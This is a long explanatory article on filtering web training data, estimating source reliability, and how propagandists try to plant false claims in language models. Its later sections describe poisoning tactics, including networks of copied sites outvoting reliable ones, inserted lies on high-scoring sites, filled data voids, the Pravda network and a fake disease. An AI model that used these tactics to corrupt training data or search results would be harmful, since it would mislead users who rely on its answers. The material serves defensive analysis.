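| English | Pages that a language detector scores as unlikely to be English | 28.2% |
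| Repetition | Pages with too many repeated lines, paragraphs or phrases | 45.3% |
| Stop words | Pages with fewer than two occurrences of common English words such as "the" and "of" | 50.4% |
| RefinedWeb | Pages that fail the three tests above or similar ones | 13% |
| DCLM-Baseline | Duplicates and pages that a quality classifier scores low, after the RefinedWeb rules | 2.1% |

The measure of success was loss on three collections of text: C4 (a cleaned web corpus), FineWeb-Edu, and a set of model-written educational texts. Models with 15 million parameters trained on unfiltered text did worse than those trained on the output of the four looser filters, and seemed unlikely ever to catch up. At 330 million parameters or more, models trained on unfiltered text did better than those trained on the output of any of the five filters, given enough training. A model with 1 billion parameters trained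 on unfiltered text reached the lowest loss, 3.37. Results on three question-answering benchmarks were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

DCLM-Baseline was at a disadvantage because 2.1% of the smallest pool is only about 14 million tokens. When Mohri and colleagues increased it to 100 million tokens, it still performed worse than the unfiltered pool.

Unfiltered text took more passes to overtake RefinedWeb when the pool was larger. For a 1-billion-parameter model, it took about one pass through the 670-million-token pool, three through a 2-billion-token pool and ten through the 10-billion-token pool. Larger models needed fewer passes. For an 80-million-parameter model, unfiltered text never overtook RefinedWeb on the largest pool.

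The researchers then added junk to the training data. Documents made of random strings did little harm to the larger models. The researchers also added extra web pages with their words shuffled. After about 11 billion training tokens, a 330-million-parameter model did better with most of these shuffled additions than without them. A shuffled page still shows which words occur together, such as "France" and "Paris".

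To estimate how much computation it would take for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text across all 240 trillion tokens, the researchers extended the trend in the crossover points. They did this once assuming 600 training tokens per parameter and once assuming four passes through the text. Both estimates were about 10³⁰ FLOP (floating-point operations, the basic arithmetic steps of training). That is about 2,000 times the computation of the largest recent training runs, which the researchers estimate at about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. They also cite a forecast of 10²⁹ FLOP by 2030.

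That figure is a rough guess. It extends results from a 10-billion-token pool to one 24,000 times larger, and some of the crossover points are also extrapolations. With four passes through the text, it implies a model of about 170 trillion parameters. It also applies only to RefinedWeb, which has no quality classifier, so the point at which unfiltered text would beat DCLM-Baseline at full scale is unknown.

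### Why a false claim differs from junk

Mohri and colleagues explain the resistance to junk with a simple linear model that learns several tasks at once. If the tasks' inputs do not overlap and the model has enough capacity, it can fit every task without the junk interfering with the rest. A smaller model can fit only some of the tasks, so its error is higher.

A false claim does not meet the condition about inputs. "The capital of France is" can begin both a true sentence and a false one, so a larger model cannot use differences in input to keep the two apart. The researchers accept this and expect that enough copies of "The capital of France is Copenhagen" would teach a model the wrong capital. Tian and Rizoiu's experiment with false capitals supports this expectation.

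Mohri and colleagues argue instead that such text is rare in Common Crawl. To check, they searched the crawl for keywords from MMLU exam questions and had a small OpenAI model, GPT-5 mini, judge whether each matching document supported or refuted the correct answer. For astronomy, an average of 2.03 documents supported the correct answer and 0.14 refuted it. The figures were 2.67 and 0.17 for college biology, 2.80 and 0.23 for medical genetics, and 5.89 and 0.00 for world religions. Most of the matching documents did neither.

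An appendix works out when filtering would help. It assumes that a well-trained model gives each answer a probability equal to that answer's share of the relevant training text, with more weight on text similar to the question. Let p be the correct answer's share before filtering, and let k_right and k_wrong be the fractions of correct and incorrect text that the filter keeps. The filter then reduces the model's loss on the correct answer by

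−log[p + (1 − p) × k_wrong / k_right].

The result is positive, and the filter helps, only if it keeps a smaller fraction of the incorrect text than of the correct text. The possible gain also depends on how common the errors were before filtering. With the astronomy figures, p is about 94%, and a perfect filter would reduce the loss by 0.07. In the earlier case of 5,000 knuckle-myth pages and 500 corrections, p is 9%, and a perfect filter would reduce the loss by 2.4.

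A filter that keeps correct and false text at the same rate doesn't raise the correct share, however much it deletes. GPT-3's filter kept text from reliable and unreliable news outlets at nearly the same rate. A filter that rewards style could lower the correct share. If polished myth pages passed twice as often as clumsily written corrections, the share would fall from 9% to 5%. Under the formula, filtering can't produce any gain for the bridge, because no page gives a wrong date.

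The keyword search provides little evidence about either example. Exam questions cover textbook subjects, on which the web is mostly right, and the researchers chose topics such as world religions because their keywords are rare. Popular myths, by contrast, are errors that many pages repeat, and exams rarely cover parish bridges. GPT-5 mini may also have misjudged some documents.

The training experiments could hardly have detected a popular myth either. A pool of 670 million tokens is about 1/360,000 of the full crawl. If 5,000 pages in that crawl repeated the knuckle myth, the pool would have about a 1.4% chance of containing even one of them, and the 10-billion-token pool would have about a 20% chance. Falsehoods in such small samples would mostly be isolated errors, whereas a model trained on the full crawl would see thousands of copies of the same falsehood.

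Loss is also a poor measure of factual accuracy. It is averaged over every token in a document, and the few tokens that give a date or the name of a disease barely affect it. A model could predict web text better overall yet give more false answers about a particular subject. The crawl also ends before 2023, so it contains little of the model-written text that has since spread online. Mohri and colleagues list factual errors and machine-written text among the questions their study leaves open.

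Computation is currently scarce enough to make quality filtering worthwhile. Penedo and colleagues found that a model trained on 38 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu reached 33.6% on MMLU, while matching that score with the next-best open web corpus took about 300 billion tokens. Busa-Fekete and colleagues trained models with 270 million to 4 billion parameters on 172 billion tokens each. At equal computation, models trained on their filtered text did better on average across eight benchmarks than models trained on a random sample. A developer who added a truth filter would therefore probably apply it to text that had already passed a quality filter. With FineWeb-Edu's cut-off, the quality filter would remove about 91% of the tokens, possibly including the parish page, before the truth filter could check them.

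## Estimating how reliable a source is

Source-quality weighting requires an estimate of how often a source is right, whereas quality filters judge the writing on a page. *Knowledge-Based Trust* (Dong, Gabrilovich and colleagues, 2015) defines the accuracy of a web source as the probability that a value it gives for a fact is correct. The definition ignores how much a source publishes, so a parish council's website and an encyclopedia with a million entries are equally reliable if each gets nine facts out of ten right.

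Popularity and prestige don't show that a source is reliable. *Truth Finding on the Deep Web* (Li, Dong and colleagues, 2015) compared figures for 1,000 stocks on 55 websites in July 2011. The reference values were the majority answers of five well-known financial sites. On the day the researchers examined most closely, Bloomberg's figures matched these values 83% of the time, slightly below the average of 86% for all the sites. The researchers suspect that Bloomberg calculates some statistics differently, which would count as errors in this comparison. They also compared flight times and gates on 38 websites. The airports' own sites were 94% accurate on average, against 80% for all the sites the researchers could check, but a typical airport site covered only 3% of the data.

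### How much each source should count

Suppose several sources answer a yes-or-no question, such as whether knuckle-cracking causes arthritis. Assume that "yes" and "no" are equally likely beforehand, and that the sources err independently. A source that is right with probability p says "yes" with probability p if the true answer is yes, and with probability 1 − p if it is no. Its "yes" therefore multiplies the odds in favour of yes by p/(1 − p), and its "no" divides them by the same factor.

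Because the sources are independent, the factors for all of them multiply together. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each source adds or subtracts a weight of

w = ln[p/(1 − p)].

If the "yes" answers have more total weight than the "no" answers, "yes" is more likely to be correct. Berend and Kontorovich (2013), in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, credit Nitzan and Paroush with showing in 1982 that no other rule is less likely to err under these assumptions.

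Suppose that a source with p = 0.9 says "no" and several sources with p = 0.6 say "yes". The first has a weight of ln 9, or 2.20, and each of the others has a weight of ln 1.5, or 0.41.

| Sources saying "yes" | Their total weight | Weight of the source saying "no" | Probability that "no" is correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five independent sources | 2.03 | 2.20 | 54% |
| Six independent sources | 2.43 | 2.20 | 44% |
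| Six copies of one page | 0.41 | 2.20 | 86% |

Six copies count as one source because a copy repeats the original whether or not the original is right, and so provides no corroboration. A developer who treated them as independent would put the probability of "no" at 44% instead of 86% and choose the wrong answer.

A source that guesses at random has a weight of zero. One that is wrong more often than right has a negative weight, so its "yes" is evidence for "no". Weights rise steeply as p approaches 1. A source with p = 0.99 has a weight of 4.60, more than twice that of a source with p = 0.9, so small errors in estimating p matter most for the best sources.

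Many questions have more than two possible answers. Dong and colleagues assume that there are n possible wrong answers and that mistakes fall evenly among them. A source with accuracy A then has a weight of ln[nA/(1 − A)]. If there are ten plausible wrong answers for the year a footbridge was rebuilt, a source with an accuracy of 0.6 has a weight of 2.71 and one with an accuracy of 0.9 has a weight of 4.50. Two of the less accurate sources now outvote the more accurate one if they agree, because two independent mistakes would seldom give the same year. When sources tend to make the same mistakes, their agreement is much weaker evidence, so the formula gives too much credit to consistent falsehoods.

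A developer could use these weights directly in training. If the model then favoured the answer with more total weight, it would give the same answer as the vote. But six copies in the corpus would each receive a full weight unless the developer removed five of them or divided one weight among all six.

### Truth discovery

Nobody knows p for most websites. Truth discovery is a family of methods that estimate it from the sources' own disagreements. Li, Gao and colleagues (2015), in *A Survey on Truth Discovery*, describe the usual procedure:

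1. Give every source the same weight.
2. For each question, choose the answer with the greatest total weight behind it.
3. Raise the weight of sources that gave many of the chosen answers, and lower the weight of the others.
4. Repeat the second and third steps until the results stop changing.

The survey illustrates this with three sources that give the birthplaces of six politicians.

| Politician | Source 1 | Source 2 | Source 3 |
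|---|---|---|---|
| Washington | Virginia | Virginia | Maryland |
| Lincoln | Illinois | Kentucky | Kentucky |
| Gandhi | Delhi | Porbandar | Mumbai |
| Kennedy | Texas | Massachusetts | Massachusetts |
| Obama | Kenya | Hawaii | Kenya |
| Roosevelt | Georgia | New York | New York |

Source 2 is right about all six. A majority vote gives Kenya as Obama's birthplace, while truth discovery, according to the survey, correctly identifies Hawaii even though only one source gives it.

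However, the table alone can't justify that result. Sources 2 and 3 agree about Lincoln, Kennedy and Roosevelt. Source 1 agrees with Source 2 about Washington and with Source 3 about Obama. Sources 2 and 3 therefore have equal support from the other sources, and a method based only on agreement can't rank one above the other.

One outside fact is enough to separate them. Suppose the developer already knows that Washington was born in Virginia and accepts the majority answers about Lincoln, Kennedy and Roosevelt. On these four politicians, Source 1 is right once, Source 2 four times and Source 3 three times. The yes-or-no weights for Sources 1 and 3 are then −1.10 and 1.10, which cancel out, so Hawaii beats Kenya. Li, Gao and colleagues report that even a small set of known answers can improve truth discovery.

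### Copied errors, reliable minorities and mixed sources

Li, Dong and colleagues ran 15 versions of truth discovery on their stock and flight data. Choosing the most common value was right for 90.8% of the stock data and 86.4% of the flight data. The best version on the stock data reached 93.0%, and a different version did best on the flight data, at 94.3%. On flights, 11 of the 15 did worse than choosing the most common value, and the worst scored 70.8%.

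Copying caused most of the problems with the flight data. Five groups of websites shared data, for example by forwarding a visitor's search to another site. The two largest groups contained five and four sites, with accuracies of 71% and 53%. Where their shared errors outnumbered the correct values, the procedure gave more weight to the copying sites and less to the sites that disagreed with them, and each further round made the mistake harder to undo.

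Keeping only one site from each group raised the accuracy of the simple vote from 86.4% to 92.7%. The researchers also gave each method the sources' measured accuracies instead of having it estimate them. All 15 versions then beat the simple vote on flights, which suggests that the weighted voting worked and the problem was in the estimated weights.

A developer can detect copying by looking for shared mistakes. Sites that make the same unusual mistakes probably have a common origin, whereas accurate sites often agree because they are right. The one version that used this test was the best on flights. On stocks it scored 89.2%, below the simple vote, because it treated figures very close to the correct ones as mistakes and so mistook many independent sites for copiers.

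Li, Gao and colleagues point out that the test also works poorly when sites copy from a good source, because the sites then have few mistakes in common. Twelve sites that repeat one accurate article can therefore look like twelve independent sources. That does no harm where the article is right, but a rare error in it would appear to have strong support.

A reliable minority can lose even when no source copies another. Every source starts with the same weight, so the first round is a majority vote, and a minority can recover only if it proves reliable on other questions. In the flight data, a leading value backed by 50% to 60% of the sources was correct only half the time. Li, Dong and colleagues examined 20 errors by the best method for flights. In seven of them, more than half the sources gave the wrong value, while at most three agreed with the airline's own website. The survey cites a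 harder task in which 62% of the correct answers came from only one or two of 18 systems.

Most methods also assume that a source is equally reliable on every subject. That assumption fails for a parish council's website that gives the right date for a bridge but repeats a legend about a well. Estimating a separate accuracy for each type of data, such as share price or trading volume, raised one method's score on stocks from 91.3% to 92.9% but lowered its score on flights from 84.4% to 83.3%. Finer categories fit a mixed source better but leave fewer answers in each category for judging its accuracy.

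Stocks and flights are also unusually well covered. A typical stock figure appeared on 66% of the sites and a typical flight detail on 32%. The imaginary village bridge appears on two pages, and both give the date as 1911. Truth discovery would return that date but provide almost no evidence of how reliable either page is.

### Google's Knowledge-Based Trust

Dong and colleagues at Google adapted this procedure to the whole web. Sixteen programs processed more than two billion pages and extracted 2.8 billion three-part facts, such as (Barack Obama, nationality, USA). Many of these facts were wrong, but far more of the errors came from the programs than from the pages, so a method that attributed every error to the page would underrate many good sites.

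In the researchers' example, five extraction programs read eight pages. Four pages give Obama's nationality as American, two give it as Kenyan and two don't mention it. The programs misread some of the pages and report "USA" 12 times and "Kenya" 12 times in total. Counting the reports therefore produces a tie, although twice as many pages give the correct answer as the wrong one.

Knowledge-Based Trust therefore estimates the reliability of both the programs and the pages. It first calculates the probability that each page made each claim. This probability rises when the claim is found by a program that seldom reports claims that aren't there, and falls when the claim is not found by a program that seldom misses any. It then takes a weighted vote among the pages on each fact. Each page's vote has the weight ln[nA/(1 − A)], reduced for claims the page may not have made. In the example, if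 every page has an accuracy A of 0.6 and there are n = 10 possible wrong nationalities, the correct answer gets a probability of 99.5%.

The method then updates the accuracy of each page using

A = Σ(c × v) / Σc,

where c is the probability that the page makes a claim, v is the probability that the claim is true, and the sums run over all the claims extracted from the page. Suppose a page certainly makes one claim, which is 90% likely to be true. A program also reports a second claim that is certainly false, but there is only a 10% chance that the page makes it. The page's accuracy is 0.9/1.1, or 0.82. A plain average of the two claims would give 0.45. The method also updates its estimates for the extraction programs, and then the cycle starts again.

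Another difficulty was that 74% of web addresses yielded fewer than five facts. The researchers pooled these with similar material from the same website. If a site has two facts each about dates of birth, places of birth and gender, the method can judge the site on all six together. Pooling gives a small page a usable score, but that score also depends on other pages from the same site.

To measure the benefit, the researchers compared the estimated probability of each fact with a label of true or false. The average squared error was 0.131 for an older method that did not separate the two kinds of mistake. Separating them reduced the error to 0.105, and adding pooling reduced it to 0.090. Starting from source accuracies based on Freebase, a public database of facts, reduced it more, to 0.054 without pooling. However, Freebase also supplied most of the labels, so this comparison probably overstates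 the gain.

The labels also favour well-documented subjects. The researchers counted a claim as true if Freebase contained it and as false if Freebase gave only other values for the same fact. This method labelled 26% of the extracted facts. They excluded the rest, except for obviously impossible claims, such as one that an athlete weighed more than 1,000 pounds. This would have excluded most facts about village bridges, so the error rates apply mainly to subjects that Freebase already covered.

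Dong and colleagues extracted enough facts to score about 119 million pages and 5.6 million websites, roughly 6% of the pages and 22% of the sites in the collection. Current language models could probably extract more facts than the programs of 2014, but a developer would still need a rule for pages without a score. Dropping all the unscored pages would have removed about 94% of the collection's pages.

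### Comparing the scores with PageRank

PageRank is Google's measure of a page's importance, based on the links that point to it. In a random sample of 2,000 websites, Dong and colleagues found almost no relationship between PageRank and Knowledge-Based Trust. Of 15 popular gossip sites, 14 were in the top 15% for PageRank, but all 15 were in the bottom half for trust. Web forums often had low trust scores too. One question-and-answer site, for instance, said the Welsh actress Catherine Zeta-Jones came from New Zealand.

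The researchers also checked 100 sites that had scored above 0.9 for trust. They read ten facts from each and judged a site trustworthy if at least nine were correct, at least nine had been extracted accurately, and the facts were relevant to the site's subject and not trivial. Eighty-five sites passed, but only 20 of those had a PageRank above 0.5 on a scale of 0 to 1. A filter based on links would therefore have rated many accurate but little-known sites poorly.

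Twelve of the sites that failed had too many trivial facts. For example, a site about Hindi films can score highly by repeatedly stating that the films are in Hindi, which is no evidence that its release dates are correct. The researchers suggest giving such facts less weight.

This check covered only sites with high scores. Apart from the gossip sites and forums, the researchers did not report a similar check of low-scoring sites, so the share of reliable sites that wrongly receive low scores is unknown. A developer would need to know that share before deleting low-scoring text. Copying also remained a problem, because the available methods for detecting it could not yet handle billions of pages.

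### Ratings by people

Journalists, fact-checkers and academics also rate websites by hand. *CrediBench* (Kondrup, Sabry et al., 2025) uses a set of 11,520 news domains with ratings from six expert sources. The experts score different qualities, such as reliability, bias and transparency, on different scales. A statistical summary reduces each domain's scores to one number between 0 and 1, which reflects what the six have in common.

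A site with a score of 0.9 does not necessarily get 90% of its claims right, so a developer can't put the score straight into the log-odds formula. The developer could first check a sample of claims from sites at each score level to estimate how often those sites are right. Even then, the scores would describe whole domains, and the raters' choices would still be open to political dispute.

Coverage is a bigger limitation. The CrediBench snapshot of the web for November 2024 contains 50.7 million domains, or about 4,400 for every domain the experts rated. Raters also look at news sites first, so a parish council's website is unlikely to have a rating.

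Lists of bad sites are smaller still. *CRED-1* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026) combines two public lists into a set of 2,672 domains in categories such as fake news, conspiracy and satire. It scores each domain partly on its age, its popularity, how often fact-checkers have dealt with it, and whether Google lists it as a security threat. Age and popularity do not measure accuracy, although they may help to identify sites recently set up to spread a hoax. The set does not cover the millions of other domains.

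CrediBench is an attempt to extend human ratings to the rest of the web. It contains eight months of data from Common Crawl, including each site's text and the links between sites. Kondrup and colleagues trained models to predict the expert scores from the text, the links and how both changed over time. The average error was 0.107, compared with 0.162 for earlier methods. If the scores were probabilities, an error of 0.107 could lower a source's score from 0.9 to 0.79 and its weight from 2.20 to 1.34.

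The researchers also trained a model to classify domains as credible or not credible. It was right 85% of the time, compared with 56% for earlier methods. This is weaker evidence than it appears that the model can detect false claims, because about 98% of the 662,575 labelled domains appear in datasets of phishing sites (fake pages that steal passwords) and legitimate ones. Fewer than 5,000 come from lists concerned with misinformation. A model that has mostly learned to recognise phishing may well classify a site that sincerely repeats the knuckle myth as credible.

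### Language models as raters

Language models can easily rate any source, but their ratings may not match its actual reliability. *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) is an early test of how models choose between texts. The researchers collected web pages that disagreed on questions such as whether the sweetener aspartame is linked to cancer. They showed five models, including GPT-4 and Llama 2, one passage for each side and recorded which side each answer supported.

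Relevance to the question mattered much more than signs of careful work. Adding a line stating that the text was about the question made a passage considerably more likely to win. Adding scientific references or rewriting the passage in a neutral tone either made no difference or made it less likely to win. When Wan and colleagues asked the models to score each passage from 1 to 5 for how convincing it was, the scores had little relation to the models' choices. Those models are now old. The passages also came without web addresses or dates, so the test covered the text but not the reputation of its source.

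Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, tested how the source itself affected the answers of 13 open models with 3 billion to 72 billion parameters. They took fictional people, buildings, organisations and other subjects from the NeoQA dataset so that the models could not know the answers. Each prompt contained two tables that differed in one detail, such as a person's date of birth. They measured how much the probability of an answer changed when they attributed each table to a different invented source.

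All 13 models favoured a table with a source over one without. Eleven preferred government agencies and newspapers to both private individuals and social-media users, and the overall ranking put government first. The models also favoured newspapers with larger circulations and accounts with more followers, so their preferences mix popularity with reliability. Under this ranking, a model might trust a parish council's date for a bridge more than a local historian's, regardless of which one had done the research.

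Repetition reversed the models' source preferences. When a table from a government agency conflicted with one from a social-media user, the models leaned towards the agency. When the user's table appeared twice, all 13 models switched to the user's answer. The average shift was 30 percentage points, even though the second table was a copy from the same account.

Two further versions of the test show that the models responded mainly to how many times the text appeared. The shift was 34 points when two different users each had a separate table, but only 6 points when the same two users were named above a single table, and in that case the models still favored the agency. Under the log-odds rule, two independent users should count the same whether or not they share a table, and a repeated table from one user should add nothing.

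If a developer asked a model to choose between several pages from a corpus, copies might therefore determine the outcome. Asking directly about the sources alone would avoid this, but it can produce different ratings. Schuster and colleagues compared the two approaches in 195 combinations of model and source type. Asking directly produced a stronger preference in the same direction in 139 cases and reversed a clear preference in 38. The models also agreed more closely when asked directly, but that doesn't make their ratings more accurate, since they may share assumptions.

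These results don't show whether the models trusted the right sources, because both versions of each detail were invented and neither was correct. When the researchers added the option "Can't be answered", most of the models rarely chose it.

Instructing the models to consider credibility and ignore repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking. Schuster and colleagues then fine-tuned a 4-billion-parameter model to give the same answer with and without repeated tables. Together with an instruction to consider credibility, this reduced the effect of repetition by up to 79% and kept at least 72.5% of the model's original preference. The fine-tuning trained the model to match its own earlier behaviour, so a model that trusted the wrong kind of source would continue to do so.

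## Manipulated sources and disputed ratings

If developers give reliable sources more influence, anyone who wants to change a model's answers has a reason to look reliable. People also disagree about who should judge reliability, and many publishers with good ratings now ask AI companies not to collect their pages.

### Ways to exploit a source score

One way to manipulate source weighting is to set up many websites that repeat the same claim. If a developer assumes that an unfamiliar site has an accuracy of 0.51, barely better than guessing, the log-odds rule gives it a weight of only 0.04. But 190 such sites have a combined weight of 7.6, enough to outvote a source with an accuracy of 0.99 and a weight of 4.60. Counting the copies as one source would solve the problem, but only if the developer recognises them as copies. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes false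 stories that spread through so many layers of websites that they end up in ordinary search results, where their common origin is hard to see.

Text meant to influence chatbots can be produced quickly. Columbia Journalism Review's *Is My Chatbot Poisoned by Disinformation?* describes a fake American think tank's website, built by an advertising firm with Israeli government money. The site published more than half a million words in nine days, including 73 reports within two days, none with a named author. The apparent aim was to make chatbots argue for Israel, though publishing text doesn't guarantee that any model will learn or repeat it.

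Another method is to put false text on a site that already has a high score, since the score covers everything on the site. Preprint servers, which host research papers before peer review, are an obvious target. A propagandist could also get a high score for a new site by copying 99 correct facts from an encyclopedia and adding one lie, which would make the site 99% accurate.

Some propagandists imitate trusted sources. Sankaran (2024), in *Top AI chatbots are beginning to spew Russian propaganda, report warns*, describes a network of more than 150 Russian propaganda sites that posed as local American newspapers, with names such as the "Boston Times". Some chatbots cited these sites. A rule that favoured local newspapers without checking that they were real would have helped the network.

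Manipulation is easiest in a data void, a subject on which little reliable text exists. A false claim there has few competitors, so it doesn't need a high score. According to Ferentinos and colleagues, hostile groups fill data voids with misleading text, either by building authoritative-looking sites around obscure terms or by quickly publishing large amounts of text about breaking news. The village bridge is also an easy target, because three new pages dating it to 1921 would outnumber the two that correctly give 1911.

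### Training or live search

A chatbot may repeat a planted claim because its model learned the claim in training or because the chatbot found it in a web search. Filtering the training data can prevent only the first. Most audits test finished products with search switched on, so they can't show where a claim came from. Repeating the same questions with search switched off would help to distinguish the two.

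In 2026, a BBC reporter invented a hot-dog title for himself and got chatbots to repeat it. The chatbots retrieved the claim through live search, so cleaner training data would not have prevented this.

The case of "bixonimania" is less clear. Almira Osmanovic Thunström of the University of Gothenburg invented this eye condition, supposedly linked to screen use, as she explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably*. She made up a researcher and a university, mentioned the disease in blogs and posted fake papers on a preprint server. Tangermann reports in *Researchers Invented a Fake Disease to Trick AI* that she posted two papers in 2024. The papers contained obvious warnings, including a statement that one was entirely made up and acknowledgements thanking colleagues on the Starship Enterprise.

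Chatbots nevertheless suggested bixonimania as a diagnosis, although in Osmanovic Thunström's tests they did so only after ruling out more common conditions. A peer-reviewed journal then published an article that cited one of the fake papers and described the disease as real. Osmanovic Thunström believes the article made the models more likely to accept the disease as real.

Osmanovic Thunström designed the experiment around Common Crawl, but she also mentions that chatbots take information from the live web. She noticed "immediately" that they had picked up the blogs, which suggests they used web search, since new training data takes time to reach a finished model. The later answers could have come from training data or search. The case shows that chatbots can repeat a planted claim, but not that filtering the training corpus would have prevented it.

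This example illustrates the problem a filter would face. A blog, two preprints and a journal article look like four sources. If each had an independent accuracy of 0.6 on a yes-or-no question, their agreement would make the claim 84% likely to be true. Since all four go back to one person, the correct figure under the same assumptions is 60%, and even that is too high for a source labeled as fictional in its own text.

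### The Pravda network

The best-known suspected attempt to influence training data is the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites. Bergmanis, Kronis and colleagues (2026) summarise the investigations in *TildeOpen LLM*, a paper on a model for 34 European languages. VIGINUM, a French government agency, exposed more than 190 of the sites in February 2024. Later investigators counted over 3.6 million articles from that year alone. They concluded that the network was mainly trying to get into training data, a tactic researchers call "LLM grooming", because it seemed to make little effort to attract readers.

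If a crawler collected all 3.6 million articles, they would equal about 0.11% of the number of web documents in the Olmo 3 mix. The network's share of the text could be far higher on a story that nobody else covers.

In March 2025, NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in 33% of their answers. Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025) criticised this figure in *LLMs grooming or data voids?*, arguing that NewsGuard had not published all its prompts, had used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had not separated answers that repeated a claim from answers that flagged it as disinformation.

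Alyukov and colleagues ran their own test in April 2025 with ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok-2. They wrote or borrowed 13 prompts and submitted each one 32 times across the four chatbots and two countries. Of the 416 answers, 21 (5%) supported a false claim and 34 (8%) cited a Pravda site. Only four of those 34 used a Pravda link to support a false claim. Most of the other 30 described the claim as unverified or linked it to disinformation, but about a third treated the Pravda story as one of a set of conflicting reports.

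Five of the prompts came from NewsGuard, five matched very specific stories on Pravda sites, and three concerned false claims that major news outlets had already debunked. NewsGuard's prompts led to 14 of the Pravda citations, and the prompts matching specific stories led to the other 20. Pravda sites were cited in about 11% of the answers to those ten prompts and in none of the 96 answers about widely debunked claims. The researchers conclude that data voids led to the citations and that there is little evidence of grooming.

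There is fairly good evidence that these citations are rare outside obscure subjects, though the comparison uses only three prompts. The evidence distinguishing grooming from data voids is weaker. Someone trying to influence a model would do best to write about subjects with no competing sources, so successful grooming could produce the same pattern. Riddle makes a similar point in arguing that the two sets of findings are compatible. Alyukov and colleagues also acknowledge that people can create data voids deliberately.

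Neither test isolates what the models learned in training. All four chatbots in the second test had web search, and the software determined when to use it, as Alyukov and colleagues explain in an appendix. When an answer links to a Pravda page, search is the most likely explanation. How much the Pravda network has changed models through their training data is therefore unknown, although earlier experiments with planted text show that this is possible.

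*Friend or Foe?* (2026) compares open-weight models adapted for different post-Soviet languages. It comes closer to testing training because people can download these models and run them without a search engine. When prompts were in Russian, a Ukrainian-oriented model resisted Russian disinformation least and a Russian-oriented model rejected it most strongly. The mix of training text, the languages it covered and the form of the prompt mattered more than which country a model was meant for. This is a reason not to judge a model, or perhaps a source, by its nationality alone, though the paper doesn't measure the effect of Pravda pages.

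### The NPR and NewsGuard test

A newer test had more favourable results for chatbots. For NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), reporters and NewsGuard wrote 30 questions based on false stories spread by China, Iran and Russia. One question was why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had actually shelled. Every chatbot given this question corrected the error. Across the full set of questions, chatbots debunked the false story about three-quarters of the time.

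NPR also compared the chatbots with search engines. A chatbot failed if it didn't challenge the false story at all, and a search engine failed if every relevant link on its first page supported the story. By this measure, chatbots failed less often than search engines, while the AI summaries that appear above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, but Microsoft Bing's failed to debunk most of them. Google objected that such questions are rare and that many of the answers counted as failures gave useful context and links.

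The stories first appeared between December 2025 and July 2026, and the chatbots had web search. Many of the stories were probably too recent to be in the models' training data, so the test mainly measures how well chatbots judge pages they find through search. Neither its good results nor its failures show whether a corpus filter would be useful.

Search can also correct a falsehood that very few sources rebut. Mike Caulfield, a digital literacy expert at the University of Washington, told NPR that a chatbot had found the only rebuttal of a conspiracy theory, a page in Turkish. A corpus filter that required several sources for each claim might have deleted that page.

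However, publishing a rebuttal doesn't always stop models from repeating a false claim. Full Fact (2026), a British fact-checking charity, found that several models repeated false claims both before and after it had written about those claims.

Governments can influence models without planting particular claims. NPR cites a study in *Nature* in which models described China's government more favourably in Chinese than in English. The researchers found a similar pattern for other countries with little media freedom, and suggest that government control of the media influences the answers. If most available text in a language comes from controlled outlets, giving more weight to the better ones may not help much, because they may all omit the same facts.

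### Who should set the ratings

Journalists and other experts can check things an automatic estimate may miss, such as who owns a site, whether it names its writers and whether it corrects mistakes. These checks would work on a new site that had published too few facts for truth discovery to score, and they would quickly raise doubts about a think tank that published 73 unsigned reports in two days. Experts can also explain a rating and change it if the site shows they made a mistake.

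Critics of such ratings object that experts may reward political moderation or official standing instead of accuracy. The way researchers use ratings can add to this problem. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2025) used ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which scores news sites for bias and factual accuracy. It counted a site as reputable only if the site had a high factual rating and was labelled pro-science, least biased, left-centre or right-centre. This excluded sites further to the left or right, however accurate they were. That may be reasonable for comparing typical sites, but a developer who used the same list to weight training data would reward political moderation as well as accuracy.

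Such disagreements can reverse a source's influence. If one rater puts a source's accuracy at 0.9 and another at 0.4, its weight is 2.20 under the first rating and −0.41 under the second.

Developers can avoid some of these arguments by relying on the law. Bergmanis and colleagues removed websites under European Union sanctions, including the Pravda network, from their corpus. They describe this as a legal obligation, not an editorial choice. But those sanctions don't bind every developer outside the EU, and a ban on an outlet doesn't measure how often its statements are true.

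Their next step involved an editorial choice. Because they still found anti-Ukrainian and anti-Western propaganda in the remaining Russian text, they sorted the documents into 200 groups by vocabulary and deleted those whose keywords concerned geopolitics, history, war or LGBT subjects, about 5% of the Russian documents. This removes propaganda from sites that aren't on any blacklist, but also accurate Russian pages about the same subjects. The five benchmarks they used to compare their base model with others test grammar, reading and exam knowledge, so the scores give little evidence of how much propaganda the filter kept out of the model's answers.

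In June 2025, Elon Musk, the founder of xAI and a critic of established sources, announced a plan to have the company's model Grok rewrite the corpus of human knowledge, adding missing information and deleting errors, and then to train a new model on the result. This would replace many raters with one company's model. If Grok held a false belief, it could write the same error into thousands of documents, and models have the most trouble discounting consistent errors. If only two pages described a village bridge, Grok might have no other evidence to use in correcting them.

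Brian Roemmele, a technology writer, has proposed that training should distrust high-authority sources. He is right that authority doesn't guarantee accuracy, as Bloomberg's below-average score on stocks showed. But authority is no reason for distrust, since airports' own websites did better than other sites on flights. A general rule of distrusting high-authority sources would also make manipulation easier, because anyone can create 190 obscure websites.

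A developer could reduce the dispute by checking how accurately sources report facts that all sides accept, such as election results and the dates of court decisions. Both sides could then check the results. The test would miss a site that reports dates correctly but misleads readers about a war or a vaccine, and it couldn't rate a small site that publishes none of the chosen facts. For ratings that still depend on expert judgment, the developer could have a different group of experts set them and see which claims switch between accepted and rejected.

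### Reliable sites that crawlers can't use

Weighting can increase the influence of reliable text only if the developer has that text. Many websites publish a file called robots.txt listing which pages automated programs may collect, though obeying it is voluntary. Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues checked 3,369 reputable news sites and 710 misinformation sites for robots.txt rules about 63 AI crawlers and related programs. They also tested whether sites actively refused requests made under two crawler names associated with Anthropic, ClaudeBot and Anthropic-AI.

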